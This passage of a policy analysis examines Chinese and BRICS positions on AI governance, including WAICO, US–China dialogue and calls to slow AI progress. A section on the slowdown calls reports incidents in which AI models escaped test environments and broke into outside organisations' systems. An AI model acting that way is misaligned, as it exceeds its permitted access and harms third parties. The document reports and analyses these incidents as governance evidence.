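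Chinese companies compete largely through open-weight models. They publish the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can run and alter the model on their own computers. Zhou's essay on AI and world order, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026), describes three such releases: Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, V4 Pro from DeepSeek and GLM-5.3 from Zhipu. Kimi K3 came fourth overall in a comparison of 189 models. According to Zhou, these models cost a fraction as much to use as comparable closed American ones, in some cases less than a tenth.

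At a UN meeting in July 2026, China presented its cheap open models as a public good that could narrow global inequality in AI, while the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

Releasing AI models openly promotes China's growth and influence but gives the government somewhat less control over them. The government can order a company to change a chatbot it runs in China, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of foreigners have already downloaded.

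### Official warnings about losing control

In October 2023 China published its Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that included keeping AI under human control. The next month, at a summit in Britain, it joined India, Brazil, Indonesia and others in endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI safety to a car's brakes, saying that a driver could not accelerate with confidence unless they worked.

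MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many such statements. In one, the speaker wants to stop AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse" and to ensure that machines never kill autonomously.

Chinese official media also began to discuss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In January 2026, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng 2026), published in the Party newspaper People's Daily, discussed why the world was paying attention to it. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, Xi Jinping made risk awareness and keeping AI safe and controllable one of the four main points of his speech.

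The November essay, published in the journal Qiushi, used stronger language. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing (2026) argues that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing warns that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. An intelligence explosion usually means a rapid cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems, each faster than the last.

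That warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, which gives more space to faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and the gap between rich and poor countries. Qing's remedies include better tools for detecting risks, safety "red lines" and freedom for each country to regulate in its own way. Qing does not specify any red lines or call for a pause. Because governments distrust one another, Qing would begin cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, none of which would restrain a model that was escaping human control.

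Qiushi is the journal of the Party's Central Committee and regularly prints Xi's speeches, so its editors are unlikely to publish a claim about human survival that the leadership rejects. But the essay is not a law or a directive. It appeared under the name Qing Yuan, without an office listed, so it carries less authority than an article by Xi or a minister.

According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post also cautions that some people may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers take the crucial term to mean a looser "intelligence burst". The essay is good evidence that Chinese officials and scholars may now discuss existential risk openly, but much weaker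 evidence that the government will make sacrifices to reduce it.

### Safety duties in force

Rules that took effect in August 2023 apply to companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. It must also prevent outputs such as calls to overthrow the state and content that promotes ethnic hatred. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images and video with both visible marks and marks hidden in the file. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites both sets of rules as examples of how governments are trying to reduce AI's risks.

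Regulators can enforce these duties by keeping a product off the Chinese market, but the duties do little about the danger described in Qing's essay. The 2023 rules exempt research and internal use that does not reach the Chinese public. A company could therefore build a system that designs its own successor, which is how an intelligence explosion would begin, and face no security assessment under those rules until it offered the system to customers. Chinese companies are interested in building such systems. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called such self-improvement "a very plain idea".

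China's AI Safety Governance Framework addresses loss of control. Chinese standards bodies issued it in 2024 and revised it in September 2025, adding more detail on catastrophic misuse. But it is guidance and carries no penalty of its own.

On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Similar plans have slipped before. The State Council listed an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it from the 2025 plan. The new standards could be important if they allow regulators to examine a system during training, before any customer uses it. They would change much less if they only added paperwork to the existing checks on public services.

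Enforcing such standards would also require people who can examine frontier models. China has created the China AI Safety and Development Association as its counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its creation a pivotal moment but sees substantial domestic challenges ahead. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither China nor the United States has an institution with both the technical capacity and the authority to deal with frontier models.

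### WAICO's membership and powers

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

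Sixteen states appear on at least one of the lists of emerging powers compared earlier. Seven of them had joined by then: Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and South Africa. India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and six others had not, nor had the United States or any member of the European Union.

SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, summarises the agreement in its briefing *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

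| Subject | Provision in the agreement, as SESEC summarises it |
|---|---|
| Decisions | A Council decides and a Secretariat carries out its decisions |
| Membership | Open to any state; the Council may admit observers |
| Training | Exchanges, courses and joint research, mainly for developing countries |
| Access to technology | A platform that matches suppliers of AI with countries that need it |
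| Global rules | Support for the UN's work on AI and development |
| Testing AI systems | No such function listed |
| Binding limits, inspections or penalties | No such power listed |

Neither SESEC nor the Chinese foreign ministry explains how the Council votes or who funds the organisation, and SESEC reported that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. These arrangements will largely determine how much control China has. If each member has one vote, the other 36 could outvote China. If votes are weighted by contributions, China could dominate, and if the Council needs consensus, any member could block a decision. Under Mukherjee's theory of status, support from countries such as Brazil and South Africa would last longer if they share in decisions than if they only receive courses.

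The Council may set up working groups and subsidiary bodies, so WAICO could take on safety work later. In 2025 the Chinese foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu expected WAICO to start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. SESEC's summary does not include guidelines among WAICO's three priorities, though its general aims include safe and trustworthy AI.

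Even with legal power to set limits, WAICO could do little about frontier AI. China is the only member whose companies build models close to the frontier, so a WAICO limit would restrain Chinese companies but not American ones. China would have little reason to propose such a limit, and no other member has the leverage to impose it.

For most members, WAICO's immediate value is training and access. The conference held alongside the signing produced an offer of 5,000 training places for developing countries, according to Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). This benefits governments with few AI specialists. WAICO's members do not seem to have to accept any limits in return, unlike the developing countries that drew on the Montreal Protocol's fund.

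China may gain without asking for a formal commitment, because officials who learn on Chinese systems are more likely to buy them and to write rules that suit those systems. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative and leaves open whether members will keep a genuine choice of standards or end up adopting Chinese ones. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China was portraying itself as the voice of countries "left behind in the AI race", according to The Next Web.

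### Talks with the United States in 2026

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, American officials raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on advanced chip exports. China's delegation came mainly from the foreign ministry's department for North America, not from the agencies that usually handle technical negotiations on AI. Later that year the two presidents made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons, but the Geneva talks did not continue after the change of government in Washington. Asia Society attributes this mainly to the use of generalist diplomats and White House officials to run the talks.

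In Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments were also easing their trade conflict. The United States relaxed some controls on AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, and China suspended its controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Tian's *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says* reports that a June commentary in the People's Daily called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States.

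Xi's visit to Washington in September produced two arrangements. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes a White House fact sheet announcing a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue also covers ordinary systems. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments announced the channel.

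Such a channel could keep the United States from retaliating by mistake. If an AI system escaped from a Chinese laboratory and began attacking American banks, Washington might take this for an attack by the Chinese state, and a prompt explanation from Beijing could prevent a response. But the fact sheet does not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained what each side would have to tell the other. The United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Under that definition, a laboratory might never report an escape it had contained in time, although other developers could learn a great deal from it.

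The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told reporters the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), the Chinese state news agency's account of the meeting (Yang and Wang, 2026), includes neither point.

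| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Government dialogue on AI | White House fact sheet, September | Foreign ministry, May |
| Incident channel | White House fact sheet, September | Government announcement, September |
| The name "super intelligence" | Both sides agreed to use it | Xi's remarks say "artificial intelligence"; Trump's say "super intelligence" |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's spoken remarks only | Absent from the report of the meeting |
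| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's spoken remarks only | Absent from the report of the meeting |
| AI under human control | Not among the points Trump or Bessent announced | Xi called on both countries to ensure it |

In the last two rows, Xi's phrase covers all AI and describes something the two countries should do, while Bessent described a completed agreement on military use. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work.

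Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. If a commander approved an attack and an autonomous drone then chose its own targets, the first version would forbid this unless someone approved each target, while the second would allow it. Without a written text, both governments could claim to be keeping the agreement while following different rules. China's abstention on the UN resolution about AI in nuclear command had already shown how much it cares about the exact scope of human control.

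The rest of the relationship was becoming less cooperative. On 16 November, the day the Qiushi essay appeared, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. At Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had said after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

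The two leaders could still put their November understandings in writing. Yang and Wang report that the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "constructive strategic stability". The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Would China accept verified limits?

The statements in MIRI's collection are consistent with China being willing to accept limits that bind both countries and that each can verify. An AI system that escaped human control would threaten the Party's rule as well as everyone's safety. Leaders who believe this will see an agreement as a way to avert a large harm to China, which could justify the sacrifices it requires. China has also accepted hundreds of intrusive inspections as a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applies the same ban to every member.

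Some possible first steps would serve both countries. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests biosecurity, since neither government wants AI to help a terrorist group make a biological weapon. A China Daily commentary proposes starting with technical safety standards, using civil aviation as a model.

Sceptics can explain the same statements without assuming China would give anything up. Warnings about AI help China present itself as the responsible great power, and its official texts often pair them with complaints about American controls. Qing blames export restrictions for destroying the trust cooperation needs, and Chinese diplomats raised chips at the Geneva talks. China needs those chips to catch up, and Bessent thinks it is "probably many years behind" in making its own. The subjects Qing would tackle first would bring China goodwill and markets without slowing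 any Chinese laboratory.

China's demand for chips does not show whether it wants an agreement on AI risk, because a government that wanted one could also ask for chips as a side payment. But the United States uses its chip controls to preserve its lead. The Montreal Protocol's members offered to lift trade restrictions for countries that accepted its limits, while Washington has made no such offer on chips, so China has little to gain by making a safety commitment.

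The form of a limit on AI capability would also matter. Suppose that, on some measure of capability, the best American system scores 10 and the best Chinese one 8. A freeze at present levels would hold China at 8, the sort of permanent inequality that it rejects for nuclear weapons. A common ceiling of 12 would let Chinese companies catch up. China might support that ceiling out of fear of AI or to close the gap. Admitting inspectors to confirm that Chinese developers had stopped at 12 would be better evidence of fear, because inspections would still burden China after it had caught up.

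China's conduct so far fits the sceptical reading better. It has created a programme of training and access, regulated AI mainly for domestic reasons and accepted no outside check on its laboratories. But this evidence is limited because the United States opposes global governance of AI and has not offered verified mutual limits, so China has never had to accept or refuse them. Beijing can call for human control with little risk of being held to it while Washington is certain to reject binding rules. The two readings can also both be true. Chinese leaders may fear losing control of AI and still consider it more dangerous to stop while American companies continue.

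### Evidence that would distinguish the two readings

As with UN votes, costly conduct would be more informative than further speeches.

| Decision | If China would accept verified limits | If it mainly wants influence and time |
|---|---|---|
| New AI law | Tests for loss of control and weapons misuse, including for systems used only inside companies | More rules on content and labels |
| Incident channel | Prompt reports of accidents in Chinese laboratories | Silence, or complaints about American accidents |
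| Inspection | Joint tests of its strongest models and checks on large data centres | Seminars and shared principles |
| WAICO | A testing body that examines Chinese models | Training and sales of Chinese systems |
| Open-weight models | No release of weights when a model fails a danger test | Release whenever it helps Chinese companies |

Domestic law would be especially good evidence because it would burden Chinese companies even without an American concession. The incident channel would show whether China would disclose more than it did about the origin of COVID-19. A report on an accident at a Chinese AI laboratory, with enough technical detail for American developers to learn from it, would be a more open disclosure.

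Decisions about open weights will come sooner than any treaty. According to Zhou, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a test of reasoning about software flaws, ahead of Mythos 5, whose American developer, Anthropic, keeps its weights secret. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 can use that ability without Zhipu's knowledge and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A government that regarded such models as close to escaping control would have a strong reason to stop their release. Yet Qing, who complains that criminals use open-source tools to mass-produce fake material, also lists open-source sharing among the areas where countries should cooperate more.

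There are reasonable arguments for publishing weights. Independent researchers can examine the models for flaws, and poorer countries can use them without a foreign company's permission. Chinese officials may also believe that today's models are not dangerous enough to withhold, a view consistent with supporting limits on later ones.

If Chinese companies stopped releasing their models openly, that alone would not show that China had put safety first, because a company that took the lead would have a commercial reason to keep its best model secret and charge for access. There would be stronger evidence if Chinese regulators published a danger test, applied it to every developer and withheld only the models that failed, since China would then be giving up sales and influence for safety. Commercial interest would be the better explanation if companies closed their most profitable models but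 left dangerous, less profitable ones open.

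## India and the BRICS on advanced AI

Between July 2025 and September 2026, India and most of its BRICS partners endorsed three international texts on AI. In all three, governments asked for wider access to the technology, accepted no binding duties and set no limit on the most capable systems. India hosted the meetings that produced two of them and presented AI at both mainly as a tool for development. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower progress, but the BRICS leaders meeting in New Delhi that month did not take up the idea. This may be because they neglected a grave danger, or because countries far behind in AI have good reason to distrust a pause that could keep them there.

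### Three texts compared

BRICS leaders issued their *Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* in July 2025, when Brazil chaired the group. In February 2026, governments at the AI Impact Summit, a much larger meeting in New Delhi, endorsed a separate declaration. On 12 September 2026, BRICS leaders adopted the New Delhi Declaration, which covers wars, trade, health and many other subjects besides AI.

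| Subject | BRICS, July 2025 | AI Impact Summit, February 2026 | BRICS, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A right for every country to develop and use AI; cooperation on technology, components and finance | More affordable AI resources for all countries | Cooperation to make AI accessible, with emphasis on the Global South |
| Sovereignty | Each country sets its own rules and builds its own capacity | Cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty" | Absent from the AI passage in Xinhua's abridged text |
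| Open-source AI | Encouraged, in line with national policies | Open-source applications "where appropriate" | No explicit support for Xi Jinping's open-source proposal |
| Safety | Human oversight, protection against misuse, independent audits for bias | Security, technical solutions and voluntary measures led by industry | Cooperation on safety, security and reliability |
| Severe risk | Prudence about human-level AI, mainly to prevent inequality | No mention | Risks acknowledged, but no restraint on frontier AI |
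| Binding duties | None | None | None |

The BRICS leaders made their strongest demands for access in 2025, when they called for cooperation to share AI technology and "critical components". They did not name the components, but advanced chips are the obvious example, and the United States restricts their sale to China. The February declaration, which the United States endorsed, does not mention components.

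In 2025, the BRICS leaders' language on sovereignty weakened their language on safety. They wanted countries to address "both immediate and long-term risks", but "in accordance with national policies and security considerations". Any government could cite that phrase to refuse a foreign inspection. The leaders also excluded military AI from their guidelines and requested independent audits only for bias. Their examples of misuse were fraud, cyberattacks and data manipulation.

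They supported open-source AI partly on safety grounds, arguing that outside researchers can examine and audit a system whose workings are public. They did not mention that nobody can withdraw a model once it is published.

The 2025 statement comes closest to discussing catastrophe in a paragraph on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The leaders wanted AGI research to be ethical and to speed up growth in developing countries. They feared that a few actors would control the technology, deepen inequality and make other countries dependent on them. Elsewhere they said that humans should keep "ultimate authority and oversight", but they did not discuss how humans might lose that authority.

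The February declaration contains even less about danger. It does not include the words "risk" or "safety", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. Its main security project is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that developers can choose to use.

Accounts of the September declaration emphasise different points. In Xinhua's abridged Chinese text, the leaders recognise AI's great opportunities and say that using it for growth and welfare is essential to a fair future, especially for the Global South. Zhang's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026) has one sentence on AI, about its "immense opportunities". Neither includes a call for safety, but webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026) reports that members also wanted international cooperation to keep AI safe, secure, inclusive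 and reliable. MK's *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (2026), an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, adds that the leaders acknowledged AI's risks but treated safety as one item in a list of desirable outcomes.

### Why the February summit stressed benefits

The Delhi summit was the fourth in a series that began in Britain in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit. India endorsed that first meeting's warning about "catastrophic" harm. The later meetings, in Seoul, Paris and Delhi, gave increasing attention to AI's uses, and the series had dropped "safety" from its name by 2025, before India hosted.

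American policy was one reason for the change. At the Paris summit in February 2025, which India co-chaired, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, and the US vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation. If India wanted both countries to sign the next summit's declaration, it had reason to avoid anything that resembled a rule. Both were among the 90 countries that endorsed the Delhi declaration, as were China and Russia. The European Union and a UN agricultural fund also endorsed it.

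Eleven of the sixteen states on at least one of the lists of emerging powers compared earlier endorsed the declaration. Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand and Türkiye did not. South Africa was the only undisputed BRICS member that did not endorse it. The declaration imposed no obligations, so a government's absence is a poor guide to how seriously it takes AI risk.

India also had its own reasons to stress AI's benefits. It has many software engineers and a huge domestic market, but no company that builds frontier models. In 2024 the government approved a national AI programme worth about $1.25 billion over five years, roughly what Meta spent on buildings and equipment every week in 2025.

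India's strength is deploying technology cheaply to large numbers of people. Its digital identity and payment systems each serve hundreds of millions of users, and it has promoted them abroad as "digital public infrastructure", a phrase that also appears in the 2025 BRICS statement. India could be a leader at a summit about using AI in schools, clinics and farms, whereas at one about catastrophic risk it would mainly have been discussing other countries' products. If Mukherjee is right that India wants recognition as an equal of the great powers, focusing on the uses of AI was an attractive choice.

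When Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced the Delhi summit in a July 2025 speech, he stressed the more familiar risk of faked digital content. He asked for global standards to verify whether content is authentic and where it came from (PMIndia, *PM's statement during the BRICS session*). Such standards would help against faked videos but would do nothing to control a dangerous model.

American pressure and India's own preferences both favoured a mild declaration, so it is unclear from the text which mattered more. But India probably needed little persuading. Its national AI guidelines, published three months before the summit, listed "innovation over restraint" among their seven principles.

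### India's year in the BRICS chair

The BRICS chair chooses the year's theme, organises the meetings and leads the drafting. India's theme for 2026 was "Building for Resilience, Innovation, Cooperation and Sustainability", which News On AIR's *India to host 18th BRICS Summit on Sept 12 & 13* (2026) connects with Modi's idea of "Humanity First". In El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), the leaders praise a "practical" and "development-oriented" approach and more than 400 meetings in thirty Indian cities.

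The placement of AI in the September declaration also reflects that approach. In Xinhua's abridged text, the AI passage appears under sustainable and inclusive growth, near small businesses, industrial cooperation and undersea cables, while nuclear danger appears under international peace and security. The 2025 statement had already treated AI mainly as a development issue, so India mostly reinforced an existing preference.

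The BRICS decide by consensus and any member can block a sentence, so India could not settle the text alone. The foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint statement in New Delhi on 14 and 15 May 2026, amid divisions over the war in Iran, and India issued BRICS's *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document* (2026) instead. The divisions were hard to hide because the group includes both Iran and the United Arab Emirates, a close security partner of the United States.

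By September the leaders had agreed on wording about the Middle East without resolving their dispute. In Xinhua's longer Chinese text, they express deep concern about tension in the region and call on all parties to show restraint, but also reaffirm their respective national positions.

The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* reports that the chair's May statement called AI a major opportunity for growth and sustainable development and stressed cooperation to make AI resources more accessible. BRICS leaders expressed very similar ideas four months later.

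BRICS members would have found it much harder to agree on a call for restraint on frontier AI. China has the only BRICS companies close to the frontier, and it could have vetoed such a call. The declaration is therefore weak evidence of what Brazil or South Africa would accept on its own. The group had already split three ways at the UN over human control of nuclear weapons.

### Where AI risk ranks

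The other parts of the September declaration give a rough idea of the leaders' priorities.

| Subject | How the leaders described it | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty | The greatest global challenge | Progress on the UN's development goals for 2030 |
| Trade | Serious concern about unilateral tariffs; condemnation of unlawful sanctions | A working system for settling trade disputes |
| Nuclear weapons | Concern about the growing risk of nuclear conflict | A revival of disarmament and non-proliferation |
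| Climate | Serious concern about linking climate with security | Delivery on existing commitments, and no carbon charges on imports |
| AI | Great opportunities for growth | Cooperation on access, safety and reliability |

The leaders used stronger language about tariffs than about nuclear war. The strength of the language depends on how far the members agree as well as on how much they worry, so it does not show that they consider tariffs more dangerous. Every BRICS member can criticise American tariffs without harming its own interests, but China, India and Russia have nuclear weapons and would resist wording that limited their own forces.

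Even so, poverty and growth clearly come first for these governments. A government that regards poverty as the greatest global challenge will see any delay to useful technology from a limit on AI as a serious loss. It will also ask what poorer countries would receive in return, as India did over CFCs.

BRICS leaders object to linking climate with security. They prefer to discuss climate in forums where developing countries have a large say and can ask for money, not in the Security Council, where China and Russia are the only BRICS members with a veto. If governments begin to treat advanced AI as a security threat, India and Brazil may object for the same reason, even if they accept that the danger is real.

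### Xi's open-source offer

At the BRICS summit in New Delhi, Xi proposed a BRICS "community" for open-source AI, according to *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S*, the BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's summary of a Japan Times report. China would support cooperation on building and using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and would hold seminars and training courses for members. Xi also invited members to join WAICO. China contrasted its open approach with closed American models and criticised countries that use blacklists and technology restrictions.

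China received only part of what it wanted. The declaration did not explicitly endorse Xi's proposal. In Xinhua's abridged text, the leaders recognised the contribution of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where governments had signed WAICO's founding agreement, but this recognition does not commit them to using China's models or joining WAICO.

The offer is attractive to India because its developers can adapt an open model to local languages, run it on their own computers and keep using it if relations with the supplier deteriorate. BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *AI Cooperation* summarises an editorial in The Hindu, an Indian newspaper, that presents open-source work as a way to depend less on unpredictable American policy. The editorial also argues that broad, cheap collaboration is needed to spread defensive AI capabilities. If attackers everywhere have AI that finds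 flaws in software, a poor country's hospitals and banks will need comparable tools to fix those flaws.

But open models would not end dependence, because China would still decide which models to release. The Japan Times summary mentions official commentary suggesting that China should restrict access to the most powerful features. This might be sensible for safety, though it would also leave China's partners with good but second-best systems, much as American controls do now.

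### India's absence from WAICO

India stayed out of WAICO although most other BRICS members had signed its founding agreement by the end of July 2026. India's reasons have to be inferred, mostly from its other choices.

Rivalry with China is the most obvious explanation. Most Indian foreign policy experts already regard Chinese influence in India as harmful, and WAICO could increase it by offering training courses and matching countries with suppliers. India rejected China's Belt and Road Initiative partly because some of its projects run through territory that India claims.

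Rivalry can't be the whole explanation, though, because India has joined other institutions in which China is the largest or an equal shareholder. It was a founding member of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Beijing, where it has the second-largest share of votes after China and has borrowed heavily. An Indian was also the first president of the BRICS development bank in Shanghai. India knew what it would receive from both banks and how much say it would have, whereas WAICO's voting rules and leadership were still unclear when its first members signed.

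India also had its own initiative to protect. Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026) says that India used its February summit to propose a path between Washington and Beijing. The Hindu's editorial also places India on a middle path, arguing for keeping AI development separate from national rivalries without joining protests against American-led models. Joining WAICO five months after the Delhi summit would have made India a junior partner in a competing project. It might also have worried the United States, whose companies supply most of the advanced chips India uses. Staying out fits India's usual policy of strategic autonomy and also protects its claim to lead the Global South.

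India could also object on principle that WAICO duplicates the UN's work. In early July 2025, the BRICS leaders agreed that the UN should be central to AI governance and that duplication of efforts "must be avoided at all costs". China proposed WAICO later that month. However, the objection is weakened because the same statement recognises a complementary role for regional and other frameworks, and because Brazil, which chaired the negotiations on it, joined WAICO.

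India's later conduct could help show which of these explanations matters most. If India is mainly concerned about status or control, it might join once WAICO offers it a senior post and a fair vote, but those concessions would make little difference if it mainly distrusts China.

### The calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI capabilities to advance more slowly so that safety work could catch up. MK reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. Their companies build most of the world's leading systems, so a slowdown would affect their own products.

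Several incidents had given them reason for concern. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. On 11 September, the day before the BRICS summit opened, Reuters reported that two months before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

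MK argues that India had a suitable forum to give a warning about AI but failed to use it. An AI system that attacks computers abroad can harm Indians as easily as Americans, and India has no control over how foreign laboratories test their models. MK thinks governments should not wait for the worst case when smaller failures keep happening. This argument does not rely on predictions of human extinction, about which MK allows for some scepticism.

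The BRICS record at the UN makes this criticism harder to dismiss. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa readily supported human control over other countries' nuclear weapons because they gave up nothing by doing so. Few BRICS members have AI companies that a slowdown would restrain, so calling for one might have seemed just as easy. China's veto may explain why the group was silent, but other members could still have spoken individually.

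Timing partly excuses the omission. India's chair's statement in May already contained the main ideas of the AI passage, before the Hugging Face attack in July and the September calls. Leaders seldom reopen an agreed paragraph in the last days before a summit, so the omission does not prove that they considered a slowdown and rejected it. But they had two months to respond to the attack. On 27 October, more than a month after the summit, representatives of BRICS parliaments again supported equitable access to AI, according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026).

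### Reasons to distrust a pause

The Irish Times' *AI might kill us all but we want it* (2026) reports that developing countries hope AI will let them skip stages of technological development, as many did by adopting mobile phones without first building landline networks. The BRICS Science Academies Forum (2026) warned that AI capability remains concentrated in a few countries and firms. A pause in AI development could delay the benefits without reducing that concentration.

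India has reason to fear that a pause on AI would divide countries into two permanent classes, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. MK says that a pause "would merely freeze the existing hierarchy" unless India combined it with wider access, public computing and systems for local languages.

Whether a pause would keep India behind depends on what the pause covered and whether India was catching up before it. Suppose the leading systems score 100 on a made-up scale and gain 10 points a year, while India's score 60 and gain 6.

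| Situation after one year | Leaders | India | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 110 | 66 | 44 |
| Everyone stops | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Only the leaders stop | 100 | 66 | 34 |

In this example India is falling behind, so even a complete freeze leaves a smaller gap than no pause. A pause for the leaders alone helps India catch up. The hierarchy argument is much stronger if India is gaining on the leaders. If its systems improved by 14 points a year, the gap would shrink to 36 without a pause, while a complete freeze would keep it at 40.

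Enforcement could hurt India more than the pause itself. To check that nobody was secretly training a more capable system, governments might track advanced chips, limit who could buy them or restrict the publication of powerful models. India imports its advanced chips and benefits from open models, so it could lose access to both even if its own companies were far below the limit.

India also has to compare the cost of delay with the danger. Suppose AI would add 1% a year to an Indian economy worth $4 trillion, and a one-year pause postponed that gain. The delay would cost India about $40 billion. If an AI catastrophe would cost India $40 trillion, about ten years of output, the pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points (0.001 × $40 trillion = $40 billion). A government that believed the company leaders' warnings could easily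 accept that a pause would lower the risk that much, while one that saw the warnings as self-interested might put the reduction at zero.

There are reasons to suspect the companies' motives. The leading developers could meet expensive safety requirements more easily than new competitors, and a pause would protect their position. But a company that slows down gives up sales and risks losing its lead to anyone who carries on. The incidents MK describes are better evidence of danger than the executives' opinions, because OpenAI and Anthropic had little to gain from disclosing that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

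India and its partners also had no agreement to accept or refuse in September. The executives could not bind their governments and had not offered developing countries money, technology or a share in deciding when a pause should end. The Trump administration also opposed global rules on AI. Distrust is therefore a reasonable ground for not endorsing an undefined slowdown, but it does not explain why the BRICS failed to state their terms for supporting one, when China and India had stated theirs over the ozone layer in 1990.

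MK complains that the Modi government has set up AI forums and missions without publicly arguing that some progress may need to slow down. India will have less control over the BRICS agenda next year, when China takes the chair. According to the Japan Times summary, Beijing is likely to return to AI governance at the 2027 summit, and Chinese state media suggest that it will be one of the main themes, along with the digital economy and green development.

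## Proposals for states without leading AI companies to press for limits

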